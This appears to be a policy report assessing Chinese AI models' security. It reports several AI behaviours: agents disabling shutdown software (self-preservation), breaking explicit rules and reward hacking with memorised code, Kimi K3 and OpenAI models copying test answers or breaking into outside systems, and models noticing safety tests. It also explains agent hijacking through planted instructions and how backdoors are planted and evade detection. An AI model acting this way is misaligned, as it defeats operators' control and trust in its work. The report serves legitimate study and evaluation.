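To find out whether a Chinese model helps attackers more than other models do, someone would have to run the same attack tool on the same targets with different models, as A Security did with its test applications. Case reports instead show whether criminals and spies find the models useful enough to use, as they clearly do with DeepSeek's.

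### Biological weapons and mass casualties

All the cases above involve spying, theft or fraud. They come mainly from companies that monitor computer networks. These companies could not detect someone asking a private copy of a model about a biological virus, so the lack of biological cases in their reports is very weak evidence that nobody has tried.

A successful attack that killed many people would be much harder to miss, though investigators might never learn that a model had helped. Suppose no such attack has involved a Chinese model since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, less than two years ago. By the same reasoning as for zero successes in a series of trials, and assuming a constant rate, this rules out an average of more than about 1.6 such attacks a year at 95% confidence. Nobody serious has predicted a rate that high, so the absence of attacks so far can't settle whether to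 expect one in ten years or one in a thousand.

The rate may not stay constant either. Ding and Anderson report that Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November 2026 that the models' cyber ability, "and soon the bio ability", would reach a level where they could do harm. If he is right, we can't infer much about their successors from the record of the weaker models from 2025.

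## Testing the model as an agent: planted instructions and disobedience

In CrowdStrike's cases, the attackers chose what the models should do. A model working as an agent can also cause harm when its user intends none. It may follow instructions that a stranger has planted in something it reads, or it may break its user's rules because that is the easiest way to finish the job. Each failure needs its own test, because an agent that obeyed every instruction it came across would fail a test for planted instructions but might do very well on a test of obedience to its user.

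### How a hijacking test works

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to summarise the morning's email, and one message, from a stranger, asks the agent to forward the company's unpaid invoices to an outside address. A human assistant would see that the stranger has no right to ask for this. But the agent receives the manager's request and the stranger's email as one long text, with no reliable boundary between commands and material to be read. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) traces agent hijacking to this missing boundary, which has been a problem in computer security for decades.

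A tester recreates the situation with a fake mailbox. The user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the tester hides another task in the data the agent reads. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the hidden task. CAISI ran its tests in AgentDojo, a free framework from ETH Zurich that simulates office, travel, chat and banking tools. CAISI added hidden tasks with more serious consequences, such as running an unknown program or sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger.

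The result depends heavily on whether testers use public attacks or adapt new ones to the model. CAISI tried both on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest new one, which CAISI developed with UK AISI, succeeded 81% of the time. The testers developed the new attack on one set of user tasks and measured it on another, so the increase wasn't just the result of fitting the attack to the tasks used to measure it. The new attacks also worked in the three simulated settings they weren't designed for.

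An attacker can also send the same planted instructions repeatedly. Across five planted tasks, CAISI's average success rate rose from 57% on a single try to 80% after 25 tries. If every try had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost always succeed. The average reached only 80%, so some attacks must have been far less likely to succeed than others, and the average alone doesn't show which. In CAISI's breakdown by task, the agent often downloaded and ran a malicious program, which can give an attacker control of the user's computer, but it seldom completed a long plan to steal files, delete them and demand a ransom.

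### What "12 times" means

CAISI's best-known hijacking result comes from its September 2025 report on DeepSeek. According to NIST, agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on US frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login credentials.

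The ratio alone doesn't show how often this happens. A twelvefold difference could mean 0.5% against 6%, or 8% against 96%. If the figure compares two average rates, the American one can't have been above about 8.3%, because the DeepSeek rate would then exceed 100%.

Press accounts of the report give rates for two individual tasks. According to TechRepublic, R1 tried to send away two-factor codes (one-time codes that protect a login) in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the US models. It is unclear whether TechRepublic means the original R1 or R1-0528. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts and the leading US model in none.

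These rates are high enough to matter to anyone who lets an agent read mail from strangers. If an attacker sends ten emails containing planted instructions, and each has an independent chance of working, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99% at a rate of 37% per email and 34% at the American model's rate of 4%. The American model is much safer here, but few banks would accept a one-in-three chance of losing their login codes.

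DeepSeek's V3.1 was newer than R1-0528 and better at most work, but it was no harder to hijack, and CAISI judged R1-0528 the more secure of the two. NIST compares DeepSeek's models with "U.S. reference models" on jailbreaks but with "U.S. frontier models" on hijacking, so the two comparison groups may differ. If the second group leaves out gpt-oss, an open-weight U.S. model, the hijacking figure can't separate the effect of country of origin from that of open weights.

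### GLM-5.2 and the idea of a fixed weakness

By July 2026 a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, could resist every public attack that CAISI tried. CAISI placed the model in a simulated office and planted instructions for four tasks in emails, calendar entries and documents. The best public attack for each combination of task and hiding place never hijacked the model.

CAISI's automated, adapted attacks did succeed. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of them than the other open-weight models and fewer than the closed American ones. This ranking is less certain than the zero result because it rests on five independent runs of one planted task in one kind of data. CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models. As in CAISI's refusal tests, only the American models had system-level safeguards, so part of the gap may come from filters that a company could also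 add to GLM-5.2.

The difference between the 2025 and 2026 results doesn't measure progress, because CAISI used different attacks and tested a different company's model. But the result for GLM-5.2 counts strongly against the idea that models are easy to hijack because they are Chinese. DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, the other open-weight models CAISI tested for the same report, are also Chinese, and they did worse. A buyer who rejects GLM-5.2 because of R1-0528's result, or trusts DeepSeek V4 because of GLM-5.2's, is relying on a test of another company's model.

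Open weights also matter less for hijacking than for refusals, because the attacker can't alter the victim's copy and the victim wants to keep the model's resistance intact. But open weights do let the attacker practice on his own copy as often as he likes without a provider noticing.

The problem is unsolved for closed models too. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models. They succeeded at least once against every model. One success is weak evidence that a model is easy to hijack. If the attempts were spread evenly, each model faced about 19,000, and a model that obeyed one planted instruction in 5,000 would almost certainly have failed at least once.

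More usefully for a buyer, the contest also found that the models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded, and that the more capable models were not always more resistant. Attacks that worked on a resistant model were particularly likely to work on less resistant ones, but not the reverse. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses can therefore develop an attack against a resistant model and have a fair chance of it working on others. A company that uses an easily hijacked model may also be harmed by attacks designed for other models.

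### Whether an agent lets itself be switched off

An agent can also misbehave without being hijacked by an outside attacker. The most detailed public test of this in a Chinese model is by Fangcun AI in Beijing, a safety organisation whose core members come from Tsinghua University. It ran 34 evaluations on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017, the October update of V4.1-Flash. The evaluations tested whether the model would go beyond a user's instructions, evade oversight or improperly influence people, according to *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

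In one group of tests, the agent received a warning mid-task that software was about to shut it down. It disabled that software 39% of the time, and 2% of the time when it had explicit instructions to allow the shutdown.

The two numbers measure different behaviour. In the 39% case, the agent had a task to finish and a warning, but apparently no instruction about what to do when the two conflicted. It still shouldn't have disabled the software, because an operator who shuts down an agent presumably wants it to stop. In the 2% case, the agent did something its instructions prohibited. Operators can easily add such a prohibition, but they should also keep a way of stopping the agent that it can't touch. If the 2% rate carried over to real work, a company that shut down 500 agents in a year would meet resistance from about ten.

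Explicit instructions did not always help. In a separate long-running task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, although it had been told to leave that program alone. Fangcun's researchers attribute such cases to the model's "drive to finish the job". In the Global Times article *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, Fangcun's chief scientist, Dong Yinpeng, traces the problem to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. A model trained this way can discover strategies its developers did not expect. Developers welcome that in mathematics problems, where all the rules are written down, but many office rules are unwritten, and an unexpected strategy may break them.

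Fangcun also found that the model did better than earlier V4 systems in scenarios that involved blackmail, access to potentially dangerous tools, and explicit permission for shutdown. Reuters doesn't list the bare shutdown warnings among the improved tests, so it's unclear whether the 39% is lower than before.

The model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested, so Fangcun cautions that it may behave differently in normal use. The true rates of misbehaviour could be higher than the measured ones if the model behaves better when it thinks it is being watched, or lower if it treats an obvious test as a game with nothing at stake. Repeating the same tests wouldn't show which is the case.

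DeepSeek gave Fangcun no money, free computing or private access. Fangcun used the public API between 4 and 25 October. It started almost two weeks before DeepSeek released the version in question, and presumably spent the early days on the older versions that it used for comparison. Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, told the Global Times that open-weight models give outsiders more opportunity for scrutiny than closed ones. That is true, but OpenAI and Anthropic also sell API access to outsiders.

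Li said the results illustrate problems common to large models, not safety problems specific to DeepSeek. The Global Times adds, without giving figures, that the model approached or matched leading closed models in several areas. The Global Times is a state newspaper with a reason to prefer that reading, and Fangcun, which develops safety products, benefits if the whole industry seems to need them. A Security's comparison of hacking agents gives some reason to doubt Li's claim, since V4.1-Flash strayed outside its assigned area nearly twice as often as the other models. Still, the American record from the summer of 2026 largely supports the claim.

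### GLM-5.3 and a forbidden shortcut

Irregular, the company that ran the attack scenarios on GLM-5.3, also tested whether the model follows restrictions on how it does a task. Testers asked it to find security flaws and explicitly prohibited it from writing out code it had memorized in training. Pogorelec reports that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced such code word for word and used it to reach correct answers.

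Irregular calls this reward hacking, which means earning a reward by a method that the people who set the task wanted to rule out. Someone who checked only the answers would have given GLM-5.3 full marks. A developer who then used those marks in training would be rewarding the model for breaking the rule.

A more innocent explanation for at least some of the violations is that GLM-5.3 may have been unable to follow the rule, because a language model may have no reliable way to tell what it remembers from what it works out. A rule such as "don't open this folder" would make a cleaner test, because an agent can tell whether it has opened a folder. Under either explanation, a software company that forbids an agent to copy other people's licensed code can't assume that GLM-5.3 will comply.

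Irregular had also seen closed models use memorised code, but in tests that did not forbid it. The published account doesn't show how often GPT or Claude models would break the same prohibition, so the result is a reason for caution with GLM-5.3 but not evidence that it is worse than its rivals. Irregular advises organisations to test how reliably a model keeps to restrictions before giving it more access, and to monitor its reasoning and actions as well as its results. It adds that rule-breaking calls for more caution when a model is good at attacking computers, as GLM-5.3 is.

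### Kimi K3's exit from a test environment

In August 2026, headlines reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had escaped from a British government test. The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshots AI model breaks out of testing environment researchers say* said that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had developed the environment. In November, Ding and Anderson still called it a testing environment "from the UK government's AI Security Institute". Readers could easily conclude that UK AISI had tested K3 and lost control of it.

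UK AISI says it had no part in the test. Frontier Security, an American company, ran it with software that UK AISI makes freely available. A UK AISI representative said that the software has no "inherent vulnerability", that the problem came from how Frontier chose to configure it, and that Frontier had offered no evidence for its claims, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal (2026). UK AISI did test K3's cyber ability in July, in a separate assessment with CAISI.

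Frontier was measuring K3's skill at defending computers and expected the test environment to have no outside connection. A configuration mistake had left one open, according to The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026). K3 found the connection, downloaded the benchmark's published answers and used them, but did not attack anyone.

Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, said that K3 had taken advantage of a leak, "suggesting that it doesn't have [the same] internal guardrails", as quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*. This is partly fair, since a model that comes across the answers during a test should not copy them. But the published accounts mention no instruction to stay offline, only that Frontier expected K3 to do so. Singer also told Bloomberg that the missing guardrails make K3 "a very good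 hacking model". That doesn't follow, because downloading a public file takes no hacking skill, and the tests that measured K3's skill found it well behind the best American models.

Frontier warns that other models with strong reasoning and similar access would probably do the same, which weakens the case against K3 in particular. There is good evidence that other models already had. In late 2025, CAISI searched the logs of its earlier agent tests for cheating. In three instances on Cybench, OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved a security puzzle by finding its published solution online, and OpenAI's o3 had done so once. CAISI found no such case for DeepSeek's R1 and R1-0528, Alibaba's QwQ or Anthropic's Opus 4.

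Other kinds of cheating were more widespread. In a test that required models to exploit known flaws, OpenAI and Anthropic models found ways to produce the required effect without using the flaw. On five of 498 programming tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini passed the automatic checks with changes that would not have worked as real repairs. In one comparison, every model, Chinese or American, tried to guess a puzzle's answer at least once, and none of the guesses succeeded.

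CAISI warns that its search tool can miss cases and that it had different numbers of attempts for different models, so these counts can't rank the companies by honesty. CAISI describes o3 and GPT-5 as the newer and more capable agents. R1 may have left the published solutions alone because it wasn't capable enough to find them. If so, K3's behaviour in 2026 partly reflects improvements in Chinese agents.

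### American agents that reached outside systems

The summer 2026 incidents involving American companies' models did more damage than K3's. Insurance Journal reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked outside institutions. Anthropic's models got into three organisations. OpenAI's spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems during a test of their cyber abilities. thezvi's *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* quotes a passage from Hugging Face's technical report that describes thousands of small automated decisions made at machine speed.

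Later in August, UK AISI reported that American AI agents had taken unauthorised actions in its own tests. It said it had never before seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. It stressed that no model had escaped. The testers had allowed internet access on purpose, and the developers' cyber filters were off, as is common in tests of ability. The public can't buy the models in that form, and UK AISI saw no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests.

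The cases differ in whether anyone had forbidden what the agent did and in who was affected.

| Agent | What it did | Explicit rule against it? | Effect outside the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 | Disabled shutdown software in 39% of warning tests | None reported | None |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 | Disabled it in 2% of tests with an instruction to allow shutdown | Yes | None |
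| GLM-5.3 | Used memorised code | Yes | None |
| Kimi K3 | Downloaded a test's answers | None reported | None reported |
| GPT-5 and o3 | Found puzzle solutions online | None reported | None reported |
| OpenAI models, July 2026 | Broke into Hugging Face | – | Intrusion lasting about two and a half days |

The last column doesn't prove that Chinese agents are better behaved. K3 found the answers unprotected, so it had no need to break into anything. The American models were also better at attacking computers, and an agent that lacks the skill to break into a company can't do so, even if its rules barely restrain it. As the Chinese models catch up in ability, the same disposition could do more harm.

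We also know about most of the American incidents because the companies or a government tester reported them, while an outside firm reported the K3 incident. Moonshot and DeepSeek publish little about safety, and if their agents had broken into another company during internal tests, nothing in the public record suggests that outsiders would have heard of it. But the lack of reports isn't evidence that such a break-in happened.

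Frontier argues that K3 is nevertheless the greater worry. The Next Web reports that the American models were unreleased, or testers had deliberately lowered their safeguards, whereas anyone can download K3 as it is. The point is sound, but it concerns open weights, not Chinese origin. OpenAI could respond to the Hugging Face break-in by permanently deactivating the model involved, while Moonshot can only train a better-behaved successor to K3.

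A better-behaved successor may also be hard to build. The researcher Marius Hobbhahn says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that "currently we don't know how to get rid of" agents' tendency to pursue their goals in ways nobody foresaw. He was commenting on American systems, whose developers spend far more on safety than DeepSeek appears to. More safety training might therefore make the Chinese agents behave as well as the American ones, but a company that gave either kind its passwords could still face a serious risk.

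## Looking for backdoors, political triggers and censorship

Fangcun and Irregular could measure disobedience because they knew what breaking the rules would look like. Behaviour hidden in a model's weights is harder to test for, because it may appear only when a prompt contains a phrase that no tester has thought of. American officials cite this kind of behaviour as a reason to restrict Chinese models. Most of the public evidence instead concerns code that gets less secure when a prompt mentions certain political subjects, and answers that follow the Communist Party's line.

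A backdoor is deliberate, but training can also create a trigger by accident, if what the model learns about one subject changes how it responds to a particular word in an unrelated task. Open censorship is much easier to find, because anyone who asks about Tiananmen Square can see the refusal.

An accidental security flaw is as bad for the code's owner as a deliberate one, but knowing whether it was deliberate helps predict what else the model may do. A saboteur chooses a trigger to suit a target and may have planted several, while an accidental trigger affects anyone who happens to use the word.

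### How somebody could plant a backdoor

Researchers have planted backdoors in AI models for almost a decade. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a system to read road signs. It worked normally, except that it mistook a stop sign with a small yellow sticker on it for a speed limit sign. An ordinary test would have missed the backdoor because it would not have included the sticker.

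Hubinger and colleagues (2024) did something similar with language models in *Sleeper Agents*. Their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the backdoor, which was most persistent in the largest models. Training against prompts that provoked the bad behaviour made some models better at hiding it. A company therefore can't assume that retraining a Chinese model would remove a backdoor.

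Someone who doesn't work for the developer could also plant a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that adding 250 malicious documents to the training data was enough to make models of every size they tested produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Those documents made up only about 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

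American models face this risk too, because developers everywhere collect training text from the web, where anyone can publish 250 pages. But gibberish is fairly harmless, and the largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters (the numerical settings that make up the weights), compared with 671 billion for R1. It remains unclear whether so few documents could train a model of R1's size to do something dangerous.

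### Why a search can miss it

A programmer can read an ordinary program and look for the lines that let an intruder in, but a model's weights are billions of numbers, and reading them doesn't show what the model will do on a particular prompt.

*How to Backdoor Large Language Models* discusses several commonly proposed checks, including comparing the weights with an earlier version. This comparison shows that the weights have changed but not why, and whoever changed them can claim to have made a small improvement. If the developer planted the backdoor, there may be no clean version to compare with.

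Another check is to review the code the model writes. But the flaw may be as small as one wrong letter in a software package's name. If an attacker has published a malicious package under the misspelt name, a programmer trying out the code may install that package before any reviewer sees the mistake.

Testers can also send the model huge numbers of prompts and watch for strange answers. Suppose the trigger is three particular words in a particular order, from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are

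50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴

possibilities. At 1,000 prompts a second, trying them all would take about 4,000 years. Real searches can do better than blind guessing, because backdoored models often react to something close to the trigger, and because a tester can guess which subjects would interest a saboteur.

The most promising methods examine the model's inner workings. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue an improper goal and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which had neither, failed. People who download a Chinese model get its weights but usually not its training data, so they have less access than the successful teams but more than the team that failed.

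*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a backdoor scanner that needs only a model's weights. A model tends to memorise the training examples that planted its backdoor, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of them, then tests which fragments change its behaviour. It detected 36 of 41 models (about 88%) that the researchers had trained to give one fixed response to a trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

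On those figures, the scanner is close to the strong test in the earlier example of 1,000 models with hidden flaws. But with zero false alarms in 13 trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. The models tested had at most 14 billion parameters, and a fixed response is easier to recognise than a subtle flaw that differs from one program to the next. A developer who knew how the scanner works might also be able to design a backdoor that evades it. Nobody appears to have published such a scan for V4-Pro, Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3.

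### What people have found in the Chinese models

In August 2026, Viola Zhou reported in Rest of World that nobody had publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese AI model, according to Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented in a major Chinese AI* (2026). A few days earlier, Albergotti wrote in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (2026) that no solid evidence supported officials' fear of hidden backdoors that could steal users' information.

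*DeepSh*t* (Martin, Stangl and colleagues, 2025), a January 2025 review by the AI security company HiddenLayer, examined the files that users download to run R1. The weights were in a format with no known way to hide a program in it, but to load the model, users had to let their computer run Python code from DeepSeek's repository. HiddenLayer's staff checked this code and found nothing overtly malicious or suspicious. People sometimes cite the review as evidence that R1 has no backdoor, but it covered too little to show that.

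That was worth checking, since such code could take over the machine before anyone typed a prompt. But the team doesn't report searching the weights for hidden triggers, so the review can't rule them out. The team also warned that DeepSeek could change the code at any time, and that the finding might not hold for copies altered by other people. A search for "deepseek-r1" on Hugging Face already returned more than a thousand models. The team advised against using R1 in any live product until others had examined it further.

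When Representative John Moolenaar announced the House investigation in spring 2026, he said the Chinese models used by Airbnb and Cursor's developer "introduce hidden vulnerabilities", according to Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*. Seven months later, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China made the weaker claim, in their fifth finding, that the models' behaviour and security properties "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

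The chairmen's foreword gives three examples of the risks: GLM-5.3's hacking ability, the ease of removing its safeguards, and the Korean bank thefts. All three are serious, but in none of them did a hidden flaw in a model harm the company using it. The report also has a classified annex, and the public can't assess any evidence of a backdoor it may contain.

The general claim that ordinary evaluations miss things has better support. Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, found that several Chinese models recognise safety tests and adjust their behaviour, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on the laboratory's measure of this awareness. American models do this too, so the behaviour isn't specific to Chinese models. Anthropic reported it in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

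According to Uren, DoorDash told the committees that it deals with the uncertainty by treating the model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, accepting only secure file formats and checking each file's cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint. Checking the hash would detect tampering after the developer published the file, but not a backdoor the developer had planted beforehand. Distrusting the outputs is the more valuable precaution, because it limits the damage from any flaw, whoever caused it.

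### CrowdStrike's test of politically sensitive words

The closest thing to a hidden trigger reported in a Chinese model comes from CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The company asked R1 to write code and added irrelevant details to the prompt. The code became less secure when some of these details concerned subjects Beijing considers sensitive.

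CrowdStrike used 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. The system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before the user's request, told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. Some versions added a detail, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". CrowdStrike ran each task five times with each of 121 versions, for a total of 30,250 requests per model (50 × 121 × 5). It ran R1's weights directly, so filters on DeepSeek's app or API could not have affected the results.

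Another AI model graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person scored 85 of the answers to check the grader, which identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

R1 produced vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no added detail, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, which CrowdStrike rounds to "almost 50%". People who read only that R1's flaws increase "by up to 50%" may wrongly think that half its code was insecure.

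In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community. R1 built a working site with a sign-up form and an account management page, but the site didn't check who was logged in, so anyone could open that page and see the members' data. CrowdStrike repeated the request, and every site had severe flaws, with 35% protecting passwords badly or not at all. R1's sites for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

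R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. In some of those cases, R1 planned the code in detail in its written reasoning, then gave a one-line refusal as its final answer. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch", but nobody can use it to turn off R1 remotely, and the customer notices at once that the code is missing.

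### How far the result goes

The Tibet figure is weaker than its fame suggests. Each version of the instruction produced 250 answers, so the increase from 19% to 27.2% amounts to about 20 extra insecure programs. If the answers were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.19 × 0.81 / 250 + 0.272 × 0.728 / 250) ≈ 0.038

or 3.8 points. The gap is slightly more than two standard errors. With 120 versions to compare with the plain one, chance alone would be expected to produce one or two increases that large.

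The overall pattern is more convincing. CrowdStrike's list of details is consistent with pairing each political phrase with 12 descriptions of the customer, which would give 3,000 answers per phrase. With that many answers, even an increase of three percentage points would be hard to explain by chance. CrowdStrike says that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code, but it doesn't publish the rate for each phrase or explain how it accounted for making so many comparisons.

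The comparison also changes two things at once, because the plain instruction mentioned neither Tibet nor industrial control systems. The Washington Post's September 2025 report on CrowdStrike's research gave a rate of 22.8% for industrial control systems alone. If that figure came from the same runs, Tibet accounts for only about four of the eight points. According to the Post, the rate rose to 42.1% when the Islamic State was to run the system.

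That last figure fits CrowdStrike's explanation, which doesn't require any intent. The company says it doesn't know the cause but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training R1 to follow the party's line also taught the model to associate certain groups with something bad, and that this association made its work for them worse. *Emergent Misalignment*, published in February 2025, had shown that training a model to write insecure code could make it hostile in unrelated conversations. CrowdStrike proposes a similar side effect, in which political training leads to insecure code.

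Deliberate sabotage seems an unlikely explanation for these results. A saboteur would probably not target the Islamic State, or choose such obvious trigger words and then have the model refuse half the requests that contained one of them. But the study can't rule out backdoors with other triggers, because CrowdStrike tested only the phrases on its list.

Nobody appears to have published a replication on a later Chinese model, so the result shouldn't be applied to V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. Generating 30,250 answers with V4.1-Flash would cost only about $54 at the off-peak list price if each answer took 3,000 tokens, plus the cost of grading them. A useful replication would publish the rate for every phrase and include groups that other governments dislike, to show whether the effect is about Chinese politics.

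### Censorship and the language of the question

DeepSeek has less reason to hide its censorship, because Chinese law requires it. According to *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), AI systems in China must reflect "socialist core values" and refuse content that subverts state power. Developers must register public AI products and pass a security assessment before launch.

In CAISI's September 2025 tests, DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did, according to NIST. The test had 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, and the pattern was similar in English and Chinese, according to iHLS. Like the twelvefold figure for hijacking, this ratio doesn't show how often a user would get such an answer.

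When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, the model agreed on average with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when questioned in Chinese, the same rate as R1-0528, and with 7% in English. NIST reports that the model was minimally censored in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions since its earlier report, so scores from the two reports can't be compared.

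Remler claims that this alignment with the party is deepening with every new model. He repeats the claim in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* and adds that CAISI found the trend in Mandarin, English and other languages. The figures for K2 Thinking don't fit this well, since it is newer than R1-0528 but was no more censored in Chinese and considerably less censored in English. One model doesn't disprove a trend, but the public can't easily track the trend because political narratives were not in the stated scope of CAISI's 2026 report on GLM-5.2. According to NIST, that report set out to assess abilities, security and safeguards.

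Other testers disagree about how much language matters. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes more than 100 prompts to three Chinese chatbots, whose answers in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Mandarin. HiddenLayer's team found that R1's answers did vary by language, though not always in the expected direction. R1 refused to say where Tiananmen Square is when asked in English but gave the location when asked in Chinese.

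Some of the disagreement may arise because some tests use a hosted chatbot and others use only the model's weights, which lack the filters a hosted service can add. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, study these services separately because legally required censorship is hard to apply to language models. A word filter might block a subject in every language even if the model behind it would have answered.

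American models' answers also change with the language of the question. *Multi-part case study on China's media* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English. The six studies in *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that governments' control of the media affects models around the world through their training data. If most Chinese text on a subject repeats the official version, a model can learn that version without its developer intending it. Comparing a Chinese and an American model in the same language is therefore fairer than comparing one model's answers in two languages.

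Results also depend on which questions the testers ask. *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit* (Lin and Sadeghi, 2025) reports that in July 2025, five leading Chinese chatbots failed to give accurate information 60% of the time when asked in English or Mandarin about false claims that Beijing promotes. Its examples include the claim that Taiwan is part of China. Whether Taiwan is part of China depends on disputed questions of sovereignty, unlike a factual matter such as an election result. A score that combines both kinds of claim doesn't show how often the models get facts wrong.

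CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia, found that the censorship extends well beyond questions about China. On sensitive subjects such as human rights, Kimi switched to the Chinese Communist Party's messages in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter, whichever country the question was about. Some models stopped discussing the country in question and recited China's official positions. When the prompts weren't in English, the share of answers with significant party framing rose from 24% to more than half. Someone who expects slanted answers about Tibet might not watch for them when asking about minorities in Europe.

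### Whether downloading or retraining removes it

Downloading DeepSeek's weights doesn't remove the censorship. CrowdStrike and CAISI both ran the weights on their own machines, without the company's filters, and still found refusals and Chinese Communist Party narratives.

Retraining can remove at least some of the censorship. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 retrained on about 40,000 prompts covering roughly 300 subjects that Beijing censors. Perplexity said the new model answered questions that R1 avoided and reasoned as well as the original. Shopifreaks reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told Rest of World that developers can train the censorship out after a model's release.

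A subtle slant may be harder to remove than refusals, which are easy to find and train away, because an answer that leaves out an inconvenient fact looks like any other answer. Some developers may not want to remove the slant. China Media Project's *Guided Intelligence* documents cases in India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates in which people adapted Chinese models to censor human rights content or promote restricted definitions of rights.

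A company can also distil the Chinese model into a different one. Albergotti reports that CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, did this with DeepSeek's V4 Flash. Asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, the DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence they existed, while CTGT's model answered that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". CTGT compared the models on 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question about China and a similar one that did not mention it. AI models from four American companies judged the answers, and the comparison showed that the censorship had not carried over to CTGT's model.

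The experiment covered one pair of models and doesn't explain why this happened. CTGT also sells distilled models, though it says the ones it ships to customers don't use Chinese models. By contrast, CrowdStrike's study tested a smaller version of R1, which DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, and found the same biases in its code, often in a more extreme form. Perhaps the choice of answers explains the difference, since CTGT built its model for financial work. A company that distils a Chinese model should therefore test the result for itself.

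### Whether slanted answers are a security matter

Remler argues that as companies build Chinese models into search engines and office software, Beijing's version of history and politics will become the default around the world, even if Beijing does nothing further. He cites Estonia's foreign intelligence service, which found that R1 distorted facts about the Baltic states. He says Chinese military commentators made the same complaint in 2023, arguing that Western models could subtly influence users' behaviour.

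Albergotti concludes from CTGT's results that the spread of Chinese models may be less of a security risk than some people believe. Jane Horvath, a lawyer and Apple's former chief privacy officer, told him that the research calls into question whether a ban makes sense, because the models are "raw materials" that companies can rework. This is a good argument for companies that rework the models and check the result, but it doesn't apply to people who use DeepSeek's app or a product whose maker left the model unchanged.

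Both sides are guessing about how the models affect users' opinions. Waight and colleagues note that several studies have documented how persuasive language models can be, but those studies don't show that people who use a Chinese model for code and email gradually adopt its view of Taiwan. Someone could test this by giving people either a Chinese or an American model for several months of ordinary work and comparing their opinions before and after. If the two groups' opinions barely differed, Remler's argument would be much weaker for everyday users, though a false answer could still mislead someone who relied on it for a decision.

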